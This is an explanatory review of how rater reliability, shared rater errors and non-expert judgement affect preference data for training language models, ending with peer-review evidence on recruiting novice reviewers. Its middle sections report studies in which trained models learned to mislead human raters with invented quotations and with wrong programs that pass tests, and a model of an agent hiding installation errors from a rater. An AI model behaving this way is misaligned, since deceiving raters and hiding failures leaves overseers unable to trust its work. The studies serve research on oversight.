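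The corrected loss, averaged over random reversals, equals the loss that correct labels would have given. If 20% of labels are reversed, it is 1.33 times the recorded label's loss minus 0.33 times the opposite label's loss. At 40%, the multipliers are 3 and 2, so each label, right or wrong, moves the model much further. The correction makes the average right but doesn't recover the information lost to the reversals. The developer also has to know the reversal rate, ε, in advance, and a single rate treats an expert and a guesser alike. Giving every rater a separate ε would not be enough on its own, because the formula would then amplify the least accurate raters' labels the most.

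Other methods let reliability vary by label or subject. *When Human Preferences Flip*, by Xu, Ye and colleagues, adapts DPO to handle reversed labels, where the probability of a reversal depends on the pair being compared. Hosseini and colleagues describe two more methods. RAPL, by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2025), estimates the reliability of each judgement and uses it to weight the training of a reward model. A 2025 method by Czempin and colleagues lets a rater's slope depend on the situation, which is closer to how expertise works. It assumes that no rater is reversed, and it still needs a trusted set of labels to decide which version of the model to keep.

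### Tests on real raters

RGPO's test on MultiPref is the most relevant, because MultiPref's raters include experts. Huang and colleagues also used 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. That dataset doesn't identify its raters, so they treated the first label on each pair as the work of one rater, the second label as the work of another, and so on, for six stand-in raters. Mean reliability was 0.646 on MultiPref and 0.617 on HelpSteer2.

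These figures average a rater's success rates when A is better, when B is better and when the answers are tied, so they are not accuracies in the sense of *p*. Guessing evenly among the three labels scores 0.33, and a rater who always identified the better answer but never called a tie would score 0.67. A mean of 0.646 could therefore come from raters who are good at identifying the better answer but rarely call ties, or from raters who are mediocre at identifying the better answer but good at recognizing ties.

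RGPO's main effect was to raise the share of ties, from 12% with an equal vote to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2, which left about a fifth fewer pairs for training. Huang and colleagues then trained two language models, Llama and Qwen, with DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. The table shows win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. Before this training, Llama scored 36.9% and Qwen 74.4%.

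| Dataset and method | Llama-3-8B, equal vote | Llama-3-8B, RGPO | Qwen2.5-7B, equal vote | Qwen2.5-7B, RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 43.7% | 46.6% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 36.1% | 37.6% | 82.8% | 85.2% |
| MultiPref, IPO | 51.9% | 53.1% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 35.0% | 36.7% | 74.8% | 76.9% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 6.1% | 26.1% | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 40.0% | 41.8% | 76.4% | 78.5% |

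Ten of the twelve comparisons favour RGPO, but only four of those gains are statistically significant. The two largest gains come from SimPO on HelpSteer2, where ordinary training had made the models much worse, and RGPO still left both worse than before training. Gains elsewhere are typically one or two points.

Further tests on Llama with DPO and MultiPref suggest that the gain came more from the inferred labels than from the weights. The labels alone gave 45.4%, while the weights alone gave 42.5%, slightly worse than plain DPO. But removing the pairs on which raters had said they were least confident raised the score to 45.2%, about half of RGPO's gain on this benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2, another test with an AI judge, the same filter achieved only a fifth of RGPO's gain once the score was adjusted for answer length. A developer who can ask raters how sure they are should try this filter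 first, since it is much simpler than RGPO.

Huang and colleagues' analysis of the reliability scores doesn't separate MultiPref's experts from its crowd workers, so it leaves out the most important test for expertise, whether the model gives the experts higher scores. RE-PO has also produced gains on MultiPref, and gains of up to seven points on AlpacaEval 2 with other data, but a higher win rate with an AI judge doesn't show that a method has identified the raters who know the subject.

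REALM provides better evidence that these methods can identify poor raters. Ghiasvand and colleagues trained Flan-T5, a small, fairly old language model, on labels from real crowd workers and compared its answers with trusted ones. On WikiAttack, where workers decide whether a comment is a personal attack, the model trained on one label per comment reached 92.4% accuracy with REALM and 84.7% without it. When they kept all the labels, a majority vote gave 84.9%, Dawid and Skene's model 91.6% and REALM 93.5%, compared with 96.3% for the trusted labels. Most of the improvement over a majority vote therefore came from estimating reliability at all, which Dawid and Skene's 1979 model already did.

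The researchers made this crowd unusually uneven by keeping only the 150 workers who agreed most with the trusted answers and the 150 who agreed least, out of 4,048. They did something similar with the other datasets. On GoEmotions, whose 82 trained raters were all about equally good, REALM changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.4 points. A developer who has already screened raters well can expect little improvement from these methods. The tasks were spotting insults, judging whether a film review was positive and naming emotions. None of these needed special training, so the gaps between workers probably had more to do with attention and language than with expertise.

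### Tests on simulated raters

Most of the remaining evidence comes from simulated raters. REALM's simulations used three raters, each with a fixed accuracy, and REALM beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 configurations, by five points on average. Seven of the ten exceptions were on PubMedQA, a set of three-choice biomedical questions, and all seven used the same rule for generating wrong answers. With three choices, that rule makes one of the raters always right, so these seven exceptions are artifacts of the simulation.

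REALM ranked the raters correctly on every dataset, but its estimates were poor on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations. Each question has two choices, as preference labels do. A rater with an accuracy of 0.9 got a β of 0.28. Because β leaves out lucky guesses, this corresponds to an accuracy of 0.64, still much too low. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that with only two choices, it is harder to distinguish a rater who copies the model from one who guesses. Short training may also have contributed, since these runs covered less than one pass through the data. On a four-choice dataset, ten times as much training raised the good rater's estimate from 0.58 to 1.00. REALM can still be useful with two choices, since it improved accuracy on both of the real two-choice datasets, WikiAttack and film reviews. But its reliability estimates from two-choice data are a bad basis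 for deciding whom to pay or dismiss.

Two of the three raters in the PIQA experiment had an accuracy of 0.1. Ghiasvand and colleagues describe such raters as near-random, but PIQA questions have two choices, so random guessing would be right half the time, and these raters were wrong nine times out of ten. This breaks the reliable-majority condition. As expected, ordinary training on the three raters' labels lowered the largest model's accuracy to 26%. REALM reached 76%, close to the 78% achieved with correct labels.

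The most likely explanation is that Flan-T5 had already learned something about everyday physics, and its own predictions broke the tie between the two camps in favour of the one good rater. But REALM's success depended on how quickly β could change. With the middle-sized model, it scored about 66% with fast changes and around 40% with slow ones, and a developer without an answer key would have trouble knowing which setting to trust. REALM is also least likely to work on subjects the model hasn't yet learned, which is where experts are most needed.

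Hosseini and colleagues tested TriTrust on simulated robots, giving each one three reliable simulated raters and one who always preferred the worse behaviour. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, robots trained with TriTrust succeeded about 85% of the time, roughly twice as often as those trained with RIME, a method that tries to filter out suspicious labels. A consistently wrong rater can even be more useful than a random one, because TriTrust can invert the wrong rater's labels. In a walking task with two reliable raters, two random raters and only 500 comparisons, the robot scored 533 when a fifth rater was consistently wrong and 263 when the fifth was random too. The difference disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. When a rater reversed only some labels, TriTrust mostly learned to ignore that rater's labels instead of inverting them.

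People who are wrong this consistently must be rare. The most realistic case is a rater who has misread the instructions, for instance by thinking 5 means "most harmful" on a scale where it means "best". A negative α is a good reason to ask that person how they read the scale, which would be easier than inverting their labels.

The simulation closest to real expertise is REALM's test with three subjects, in which each rater was right 90% of the time in one subject and 10% of the time in the other two. REALM estimated a separate reliability, β, for each rater in each subject. When rater errors were random, the largest model reached 61.4% accuracy with this method, compared with 54.9% with ordinary training and 64.8% with correct labels. A developer could likewise estimate each rater's reliability separately for, say, cardiology and tax law, though each estimate would then be based on fewer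 labels.

But even these raters make their mistakes independently. Real non-experts tend to be fooled by the same polished but wrong answers, and their agreement then raises a latent-quality model's estimate of their accuracy.

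## Errors that raters share and more ratings do not remove

Non-experts tend to make the same mistakes because they rely on the same few cues. Someone who can't check a drug dose can still see how long an answer is, how fluently it reads and how confident it sounds. If ten such raters choose a wrong answer because it sounds more confident, adding more raters who judge the same way makes the label look more certain without correcting it.

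### How many raters a group is worth

The overlap between two raters' mistakes is a correlation, ρ. It is 0 when their mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. If every two raters in a group of n have the same correlation, averaging their labels reduces error only as much as averaging the labels of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent raters. With a correlation of 0.3, ten raters count as 10/3.7, or about 2.7. As the group grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so no number of raters with this correlation counts as more than 3.3.

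| Correlation (ρ) | 3 raters count as | 10 raters count as | 100 raters count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A developer can estimate ρ from gold questions. Two raters who are each wrong on 20% of questions should both be wrong on 4% if their mistakes are independent. If both are wrong on 8.8%, the correlation is (0.088 − 0.04)/(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.3.

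Survey researchers use the same formula for people who live or work together. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies it to raters who work in groups of 200 with shared conditions. With a correlation of only 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters count as about 48 independent raters. The paper uses 0.1 as an illustration, since nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF raters.

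Spreading labels over new pairs makes better use of raters whose errors are random, but it only partly helps with shared errors. It helps if something peculiar to one pair misled all the raters. If a confident answer misled them, the next pair will probably contain one too.

The formula also measures only how much the average would vary by chance, and a very stable average can be wrong. Suppose each rater is right 95% of the time on 70% of pairs, but only 40% of the time on the other 30%, where the worse answer is better written. One rater is then right on 78.5% of all pairs. Adding raters lowers that figure to about 75% for a majority of 25 and 70% for a very large crowd, which always chooses the better-written answer on the 30% of pairs where it is worse.

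### The outvoted expert

Suppose four non-experts are right on 80 of 100 pairs and all wrong on the same 20. One expert is right on 95, with mistakes spread evenly:

| | Expert right | Expert wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Non-experts wrong | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

A majority vote is right on 80 of the 100 pairs, the same as without the expert, so the developer gains nothing by paying the expert. A latent-quality model such as Dawid and Skene's does no better. Because the four non-experts always agree, the model estimates that they are perfectly accurate. The expert agrees with them on 77 pairs (76 where all five are right and 1 where all five are wrong), so the model estimates the expert's accuracy at about 77%. It counts the 19 pairs on which only the expert was right as expert mistakes. A developer who used these estimates to remove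 the least reliable rater would remove the expert.

Gold questions would reveal the true accuracies, but the developer would still combine the votes incorrectly if they treated the raters as independent. A rater with an accuracy of 0.8 is right four times for every mistake, so four independent votes give odds of 4⁴, or 256 to 1. The expert's vote gives odds of 19 to 1 the other way. The developer would therefore calculate odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of the non-experts, but the expert is right on 19 of the 23 pairs where they disagree. Counting the four non-experts as a single vote gives the correct odds, 19 to 4 in the expert's favour.

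The developer has to compare the raters' agreement with their accuracy to know that the four should count as one, and this requires gold questions. Two independent raters who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of pairs, but these four agree on all of them. Real non-experts won't be this uniform, but agreement well above the rate expected from their accuracy is a sign of shared error.

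### Confidence as a substitute for checking

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, measured how one such cue affects raters. They had language models of the time, including Llama 2 and Falcon, write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice. Hidden instructions made some answers cautious and others assertive. Crowd workers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. Leaving out answers in which the model refused the request, the two groups found factual errors at these rates:

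| Style of answer | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers ranked the three styles in the opposite order to the researchers. They found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Adding more crowd workers would have made their 2.2% figure more precise but no closer to the researchers' 24.6%.

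The instructions told workers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but workers had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for a pair of answers and typically more than £13 an hour, so they must usually have spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in two answers. They don't seem to have been careless, though. In a companion experiment, Hosking and colleagues planted answers to a different prompt, and workers rated these lower than the genuine answer more than 97% of the time.

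The planted answers also revealed a problem with Coyne's recommendation to split a rating into separate dimensions. Workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, although a true statement remains true under the wrong prompt. Their general impression of an answer had evidently affected their ratings on the separate dimensions.

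When other workers gave each answer a single score for overall quality, the scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. Factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals did. Workers also preferred longer answers, up to the point where they became repetitive.

The researchers knew what they were testing, so they were not neutral experts. They also checked only about 60 answers in each style. Chance could therefore account for much of the difference between 12.5% and 24.6%, though it can't account for the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

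### Helpfulness ratings and emotional support

*What Users Cannot See* compares lay and trained raters on newer models. The researchers had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice, either with no special instruction or in the role of a close friend or a therapist. Both roles made the replies more soothing, but the replies written as a friend more often endorsed the user's view of what had happened and who was to blame, while those written as a therapist more often suggested another way of looking at it.

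Ninety-four American adults rated 90 of these replies, with about three raters per reply. They scored helpfulness from 0 to 4, and the averages were 2.87 for the friend, 2.78 for the therapist and 2.73 for the default. The difference between friend and therapist was small enough to pass an equivalence test specified in advance. Preference labels from these raters would therefore contain almost no information about endorsement, however many the developer bought.

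The study also asked lay raters to look for endorsement directly. A majority vote found 18 of the 30 instances that both clinically trained raters had marked, or 60%, and correctly passed over 86% of the cases that both had marked as free of endorsement. Some of the misses may be random error rather than shared error, because lay raters hardly agreed with each other about endorsement (intraclass correlation of 0.08). If their mistakes were independent and each person found about 57% of instances, a majority of three would find 60%, and a larger panel would find more.

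It is also unclear how much harm endorsement does. The study didn't follow any users, and a person who feels wronged is sometimes right. The test also included only instances that both trained raters had marked, which leaves out the most debatable ones.

### What training does with a shared error

When raters share an error, training on their labels makes it worse, because training pushes the model toward answers that score highly, including those that raters overrate.

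Suppose one in ten of a model's answers contains a polished error that raters prefer to a correct answer, and raters otherwise choose correctly. On random pairs, they go wrong only when one answer has such an error and the other doesn't, which is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. An accuracy of about 82% would satisfy most developers. Now let a reward model that has learned these preferences choose the best of several answers:

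| Answers to choose from | Chance that the chosen answer has the polished error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 16 | 81% |
| 64 | 99.9% |

The reward model chooses the polished error even if it appears only once. If the 18% of mistakes were random instead, correct answers would still score higher on average, and a well-trained reward model would usually choose one. Raters with the same accuracy can therefore produce opposite results, and a developer can't tell from accuracy alone which to expect.

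In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), real people judged models before and after this kind of training. On one task, a small model, Llama-2-7B, chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences from users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. On the other task, a coding model wrote short programs and was rewarded if they passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

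Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer to a question. Ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes for each program, and could run it. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after training, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The table shows how often they approved outputs that were wrong:

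| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training | Raters whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

With the task-specific reward model, 58.5% of the raters' verdicts were wrong after training, which is worse than chance. The last column shows that the error was shared, since most raters got worse in the same direction. They were still trying, and on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after training than before.

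The trained model supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics that sounded relevant, whereas the original model's were sometimes nonsense. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test a rater wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong.

These raters could read and program well, but they had only three minutes, and a passage averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which would take perhaps fifteen minutes to read. The time limit put them in much the same position as non-experts who lack the knowledge to check.

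### A challenge to the 2024 result

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, re-ran part of this work and found serious flaws. During training, the code cut each passage to 482 tokens, so the model usually couldn't have worked out the right answer. The reward models scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, without the passage, so they could reward only how convincing the argument sounded. In the re-run, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

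Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the general reward model the full passage. They also switched to a language model that could read longer texts and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose substantially along with the reward. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy was lower than with the full passage, but it didn't fall during training as it had in the original set-up. The missing text therefore explains much of the difference, though the older model or the lack of step-by-step reasoning must have contributed too.

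They tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with human raters. The programming task has a milder version of the same flaw, since about 30% of its problem descriptions were too long to fit. In a reply included with the critique, the original researchers say the missing passage is realistic because people with limited time can't check a long source either.

The critique is convincing about ordinary RLHF. A model need not become misleading if both it and the reward model used to train it can read the source. But the reply's point about unqualified raters is reasonable. A reward model that never saw the passage is a fair substitute for a rater who can't use it, and rewarding arguments on that basis did produce a more persuasive model. The setup was less realistic in hiding the evidence from the model too, because the model could then improve only its persuasiveness.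 The flaws also don't change the finding that human raters who had the passage in front of them still approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that a similar problem can arise even with flawless code and unlimited labels. In its model, raters see only part of what happened and choose according to what they believe happened.

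Their main example is an AI agent that has installed a graphics driver and may go on to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running other programs on its chips. The rater sees only the log. The agent can install CUDA normally, install it with error messages hidden, or stop. If the log has no message about CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure, and here considers both equally likely:

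| Outcome | True value | Log entry for CUDA | Value in the rater's eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | success | 11 |
| Installation fails, error shown | −4 | error | −4 |
| Installation fails, error hidden | −5 | none | −2 |
| Agent stops | 1 | none | −2 |

The −2 is the average of −5 and 1. If half of all installations succeed, installing normally is worth (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5, and the rater values it correctly. Hiding errors is worth (11 − 5)/2 = 3, but the rater values it at (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5. Training therefore teaches the agent to hide its errors. With these values, this happens unless the rater is more than 83% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure.

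A more suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem. Suppose only one installation in ten succeeds, so the agent should stop. A rater who is 90% sure that an empty log hides a failure values stopping at 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with the errors shown is worth −2.5, so the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail to avoid looking dishonest.

Lang and colleagues call these two failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the agent gets a better rating by making raters overestimate it more. In overjustification, the agent makes raters underestimate it less but performs worse. They prove that when each situation always produces the same observation, an agent that raters judge best but that isn't actually best must show at least one of these failures, compared with a truly best agent. The result also covers DPO.

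The theorem is about evidence that raters can't see, but an answer they can't understand has much the same effect. A cardiologist recognizes a wrong dose, while a non-expert has to guess whether it is right. Other non-experts will probably guess the same way, so they share the error.

A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could try to correct for those beliefs. In four simulated cases where ordinary training failed, this correction produced the best behaviour in three, though apparently by luck in one of them. It did not do so in the first example above. There, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the developer can't learn from the labels how much the rater minds the hiding. Real raters' beliefs are also much harder to write down than a single probability.

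A rater who sees and understands everything may still not foresee the consequences of following an answer. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem, in which people misjudge how advice will turn out for them after the conversation ends. Raters can all make this mistake if they judge an answer on the day it appears.

### Working conditions as a common cause

Raters may also share errors because they work under the same stressful conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who spend long periods under strain, or reading about abuse and self-harm, may begin to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. This hypothesis is plausible, but their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, and they present no measurements of preference labels.

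Their calculation does show why a small shift would matter. If 20% of labels come from raters in this state, and these raters choose the more validating answer 15 percentage points more often than they otherwise would, that answer's overall share rises by three points, for example from 50% to 53%. The share rises even if the raters judge independently, because their choices shift in the same direction. To fit a share of 53%, the reward model has to raise the validating answer's score by about 0.12 relative to the other answer's.

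If training then finds the exact optimum, it multiplies the odds that the model gives the validating answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With a λ of 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3. The effect in practice could be quite different.

The paper proposes an audit based on five predictions. Four concern the behaviour of finished models, which outsiders can test. For example, affected models should be especially validating when a user is distressed but not when the question is neutral, and they should spend more of a reply on validation before redirecting the user. Such patterns would be weak evidence, because a company might have designed its chatbot to behave that way. The remaining prediction is that a rater's preference for validating answers should grow with exposure to distressing material. This is a much better test,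 but it requires the company's own records.

A developer could test this prediction fairly cheaply by randomly assigning raters to distressing or neutral tasks, then having them all label the same set of pairs. If the two groups' labels differ, the earlier tasks are the likely cause. Comparing raters whose work wasn't randomly assigned would be less convincing, since suppliers may give the most distressing material to particular people.

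### Whether reward models can outgrow their raters' mistakes

Surface cues are often informative, because people who know a subject tend to write about it more clearly and in more detail. If the longer answer is better in 65% of pairs, a rater who looks only at length will be right 65% of the time. That is useful if the alternative is guessing, but ten such raters are no more accurate than one. Ghafouri and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical of preference data, accept that many tasks have a clear enough winner for ordinary ratings to work.

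But raters don't always choose the right cues. In the researchers' own checks for *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, answers in complex language had fewer factual errors (18.6%) than answers in simple language (25.0%), but the crowd workers found about as many errors in both. They seem to have ignored complexity, which might have helped them a little, and relied on how confident an answer sounded, which misled them. A cue such as length can also stop working after training, because a model can learn to write longer answers without learning anything else.

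A reward model may learn what raters were trying to judge instead of copying their shared mistakes. For example, it has usually learned a lot of pharmacology before it trains on any labels. If raters mostly prefer the answer with the correct dose, the model may learn that rule and treat the exceptions as noise. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that, without additional techniques, this approach still trains the model as if raters' beliefs were correct. It depends on the model having built-in tendencies that lead it to the true goal anyway.

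This should work best when raters' mistakes follow no simple pattern. Mistakes that depend on an answer's length or confidence are harder to overcome, because a reward model can learn to measure length far more easily than to check a dose. Wu's reward models relied more on length as their labels got worse, which is a bad sign. The re-run by Chandna and colleagues is more encouraging. Their reward model had learned from the preferences of ordinary chatbot users, but training against it still made answers more accurate once the reward model could read the passage. Checking an answer against a passage takes only careful reading, though, so this is limited evidence about subjects that require years of study.

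The deciding evidence would come from pairs where the cue conflicts with the truth. A developer would train one reward model on experts' labels and another on non-experts' labels of the same pairs. MultiPref could supply this training data. The developer would then test both models on new pairs where experts with plenty of time had established that the longer, more confident answer was wrong. If the non-experts' reward model did clearly better on these pairs than the non-experts themselves, it would have learned more than their habits. Distinguishing 40% accuracy from 50%, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes about 270 such pairs.

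The developer should then train a language model against each reward model and have experts rate its answers at several stages of training, because a reward model can pass a test on ordinary answers and still misjudge the answers that the language model learns to give. If the experts' ratings rise along with the reward, the non-experts' labels were good enough for that subject. If the reward keeps rising while the experts' ratings fall, buying more of the same labels won't help.

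## Recruiting and training less experienced judges: evidence from peer review

When more labels from the same raters won't help, a developer has to find other raters or improve the ones it has. AI laboratories publish almost nothing about how well either works. Academic peer review has a much longer public record, and the closest comparison is with machine-learning conferences, where researchers in the field present most of their work. Authors submit papers, several reviewers score each one and write comments, and a more senior meta-reviewer (or area chair) reads the reviews and recommends a decision. As in expert rating, the judges need specialist knowledge, and there is no answer key for checking their scores.

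### Conferences that outgrew their reviewers

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) received 1,678 submissions in 2014 (Wei, Holt and colleagues, *The ML Community Must Build an AI-Augmented Peer-Review Ecosystem*, 2026). In 2025, its main track alone received 21,575 (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 9,653 submissions in 2024. In 2026, it received 24,661 and accepted 6,552 (ICML fact sheet, 2026).

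Between 2016 and 2025, submissions to NeurIPS grew about ninefold, from about 2,400, while the number of reviewers grew about sixfold, from 3,242 to 20,518. The organisers could find people, but too few who knew the subject. The NeurIPS chairs write that recruiting on this scale makes it more likely that less experienced people will handle a paper, and that even experienced reviewers may struggle with topics whose expert communities are still emerging. Su and Su also say in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of high-quality reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions.

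The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) has begun to limit demand for reviews instead. About 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without review, and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. For the 2027 conference, ICLR allows each author to submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. A developer could likewise stop collecting preferences in subjects where it can't find judges, but then the model wouldn't improve in those subjects.

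### Recruiting through the authors

Conferences more often respond by accepting less qualified reviewers. In 2016 NeurIPS asked each submission's authors to name at least one of themselves who was willing to review. *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) reports that this produced 1,176 reviewers, or 36% of the total, and that 70% of these recruits were PhD students.

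An analysis of that year's scores found no significant difference between these reviewers and the invited ones, except that the newcomers were slightly harsher about how clearly papers were written. The newcomers also agreed with other reviewers about as often as the invited reviewers did. These results suggest that the newcomers weren't more lenient, but they don't show that either group judged the papers correctly.

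In 2020 NeurIPS asked meta-reviewers to rate the reviews. Reviews from people recruited through submissions were only slightly worse than those from invited reviewers. People reviewing for a major machine-learning conference for the first time got higher ratings than those who had done it before. Newcomers probably don't know more than veterans, so their higher ratings likely come from trying harder.

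### Choosing reviewers by a trial review

For ICML 2020, Stelmakh and colleagues recruited people with even less experience, most of whom would not have met the relaxed criteria. They chose among them by the quality of a sample review.

The researchers advertised on mailing lists at five leading American universities, mainly to master's students and junior PhD students, and 200 people volunteered. The 187 who said which papers they would like to read each received reviewing guidelines and one of 19 manuscripts that had no public reviews. Of these, 134 completed a review. The researchers removed the numerical scores so that assessors would judge the comments and not the verdict. For 14 of the manuscripts, the authors assessed the reviews they had received, and the research team or an outside expert assessed the reviews of all 19. The researchers invited the 52 people whose reviews had impressed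 everyone who read them, and all 52 accepted.

Most of the 52 people selected would not have qualified under ICML's usual criteria for self-nominated reviewers, which required two papers at leading conferences and experience reviewing for one. Only 12% met both conditions, almost the same as the 13% among all 134 applicants. These percentages imply that about 6 of the 17 applicants who met the criteria won a place (35%), compared with 46 of the 117 who didn't (39%). The assessors hadn't seen anyone's record. So within this group, a publication and reviewing record didn't predict who would write a good review. The numbers are small, and nearly everyone came from a highly selective university, so records may matter more in a mixed pool.

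The novices then reviewed real submissions. They could ask a senior researcher questions at any time, and received examples of how to handle each stage, such as leading a discussion between reviewers. The organisers noticed that many first drafts of the reviews discussed the authors instead of the paper, and asked for corrections. They also sent the novices a few more reminders than other reviewers got. This support took about half the effort a meta-reviewer normally spends overseeing around 20 papers.

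Meta-reviewers, who didn't know which reviewers were novices, rated reviews as below expectations (1), meeting them (2) or exceeding them (3). The table compares the novices with the 2,060 reviewers whom ICML had invited and the 952 who had nominated themselves:

| | Novices | Invited | Self-nominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of review (1–3) | 2.26 | 2.11 | 2.02 |
| Length of review, in characters | 4,759 | 2,953 | 2,647 |
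| Self-rated expertise (1–4) | 2.83 | 3.01 | 2.92 |
| Self-rated confidence (1–4) | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.02 |
| Sent in at least one review on time | 92% | 79% | 84% |
| Joined the discussion of a paper | 68% | 60% | 54% |
| Revised the review after the authors replied | 61% | 47% | 34% |

The novices' reviews got the highest ratings, and the gaps with the other two groups are unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison with self-nominated reviewers is the most useful for a developer. Both groups were mostly early in their careers, but the self-nominated reviewers were selected on their records and the novices on a sample of their work. The novices' reviews were rated 0.24 points higher.

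The novices reported less expertise than the invited reviewers but the same confidence. Some of this confidence may have been justified, because the papers they reviewed suited them better. Even so, a developer trying to identify raters who lack the expertise for a task should ask how well they know the subject rather than how confident they are in their answers.

### Other explanations for the novices' ratings

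University affiliation alone doesn't explain the result. Stelmakh and colleagues looked at 305 ordinary ICML reviewers from the same five elite universities, and their average was 2.11, the same as for invited reviewers in general.

Workload and matching are harder to rule out. Each novice reviewed three papers, while other reviewers averaged 5.4. The organisers also assigned the novices' papers by hand, adding an extra review to the usual three per paper. As a result, 99% of the novices' papers were ones they had asked for, compared with 88% for other reviewers, and the papers were closer in wording to the novices' own work. A lighter workload and more familiar papers should help reviewers at any level of experience.

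The experiment also can't separate the effects of selection and mentoring, because every novice was both selected and mentored. A developer could separate them by mentoring a random half of the raters who pass a trial and hiring a few people who failed it. The effort people put into their first reviews is another possible cause, given the NeurIPS 2020 result. Stelmakh and colleagues point out that the novices' lead at ICML was considerably larger than the first-timers' lead at NeurIPS, which suggests that novelty doesn't fully explain the ICML result. The novices may also have guessed that the organisers hoped they would do well.

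The most serious limitation for anyone collecting ratings is that the meta-reviewers rated the quality of the reviews, and nobody checked whether the novices were right about which papers deserved acceptance. ICML didn't define "quality", and the novices' reviews were about two-thirds longer than average. Meta-reviewers in a hurry may favour longer reviews, just as raters tend to favour longer answers from a chatbot. The novices gave papers an average score of 3.34 out of 6, close to the main pool's 3.25, so they weren't unusually harsh or generous, but a reviewer could match that average while scoring the wrong papers highly.

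The experiment is therefore good evidence that selection, mentoring, close matching and a light load can together turn inexperienced people into conscientious reviewers, but weak evidence that they judge correctly.

### How often two expert panels disagree

Novice reviewers can make mistakes and still be as good as a conference's existing reviewers, who often disagree with each other. In 2014, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. When NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021, the committees disagreed on 23%, and about half of the accepted papers would have changed if NeurIPS had rerun the process (Bogner and Verdecchia, 2026, *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering*). If both committees had accepted a quarter of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.25 × 0.75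 = 37.5%, so the reviewers clearly did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, returned to its scores in 2021 with a simple latent-quality model:

score = quality of the paper + leniency of the reviewer + reviewer's own view of that paper

The first term is what reviewers agree on about a paper's quality, and the second is how lenient a reviewer is across all papers. The third is everything else, including mistakes and taste. After adjusting for leniency, Cortes and Lawrence attributed about half of the variation in scores to the papers' quality and half to reviewers' individual views.

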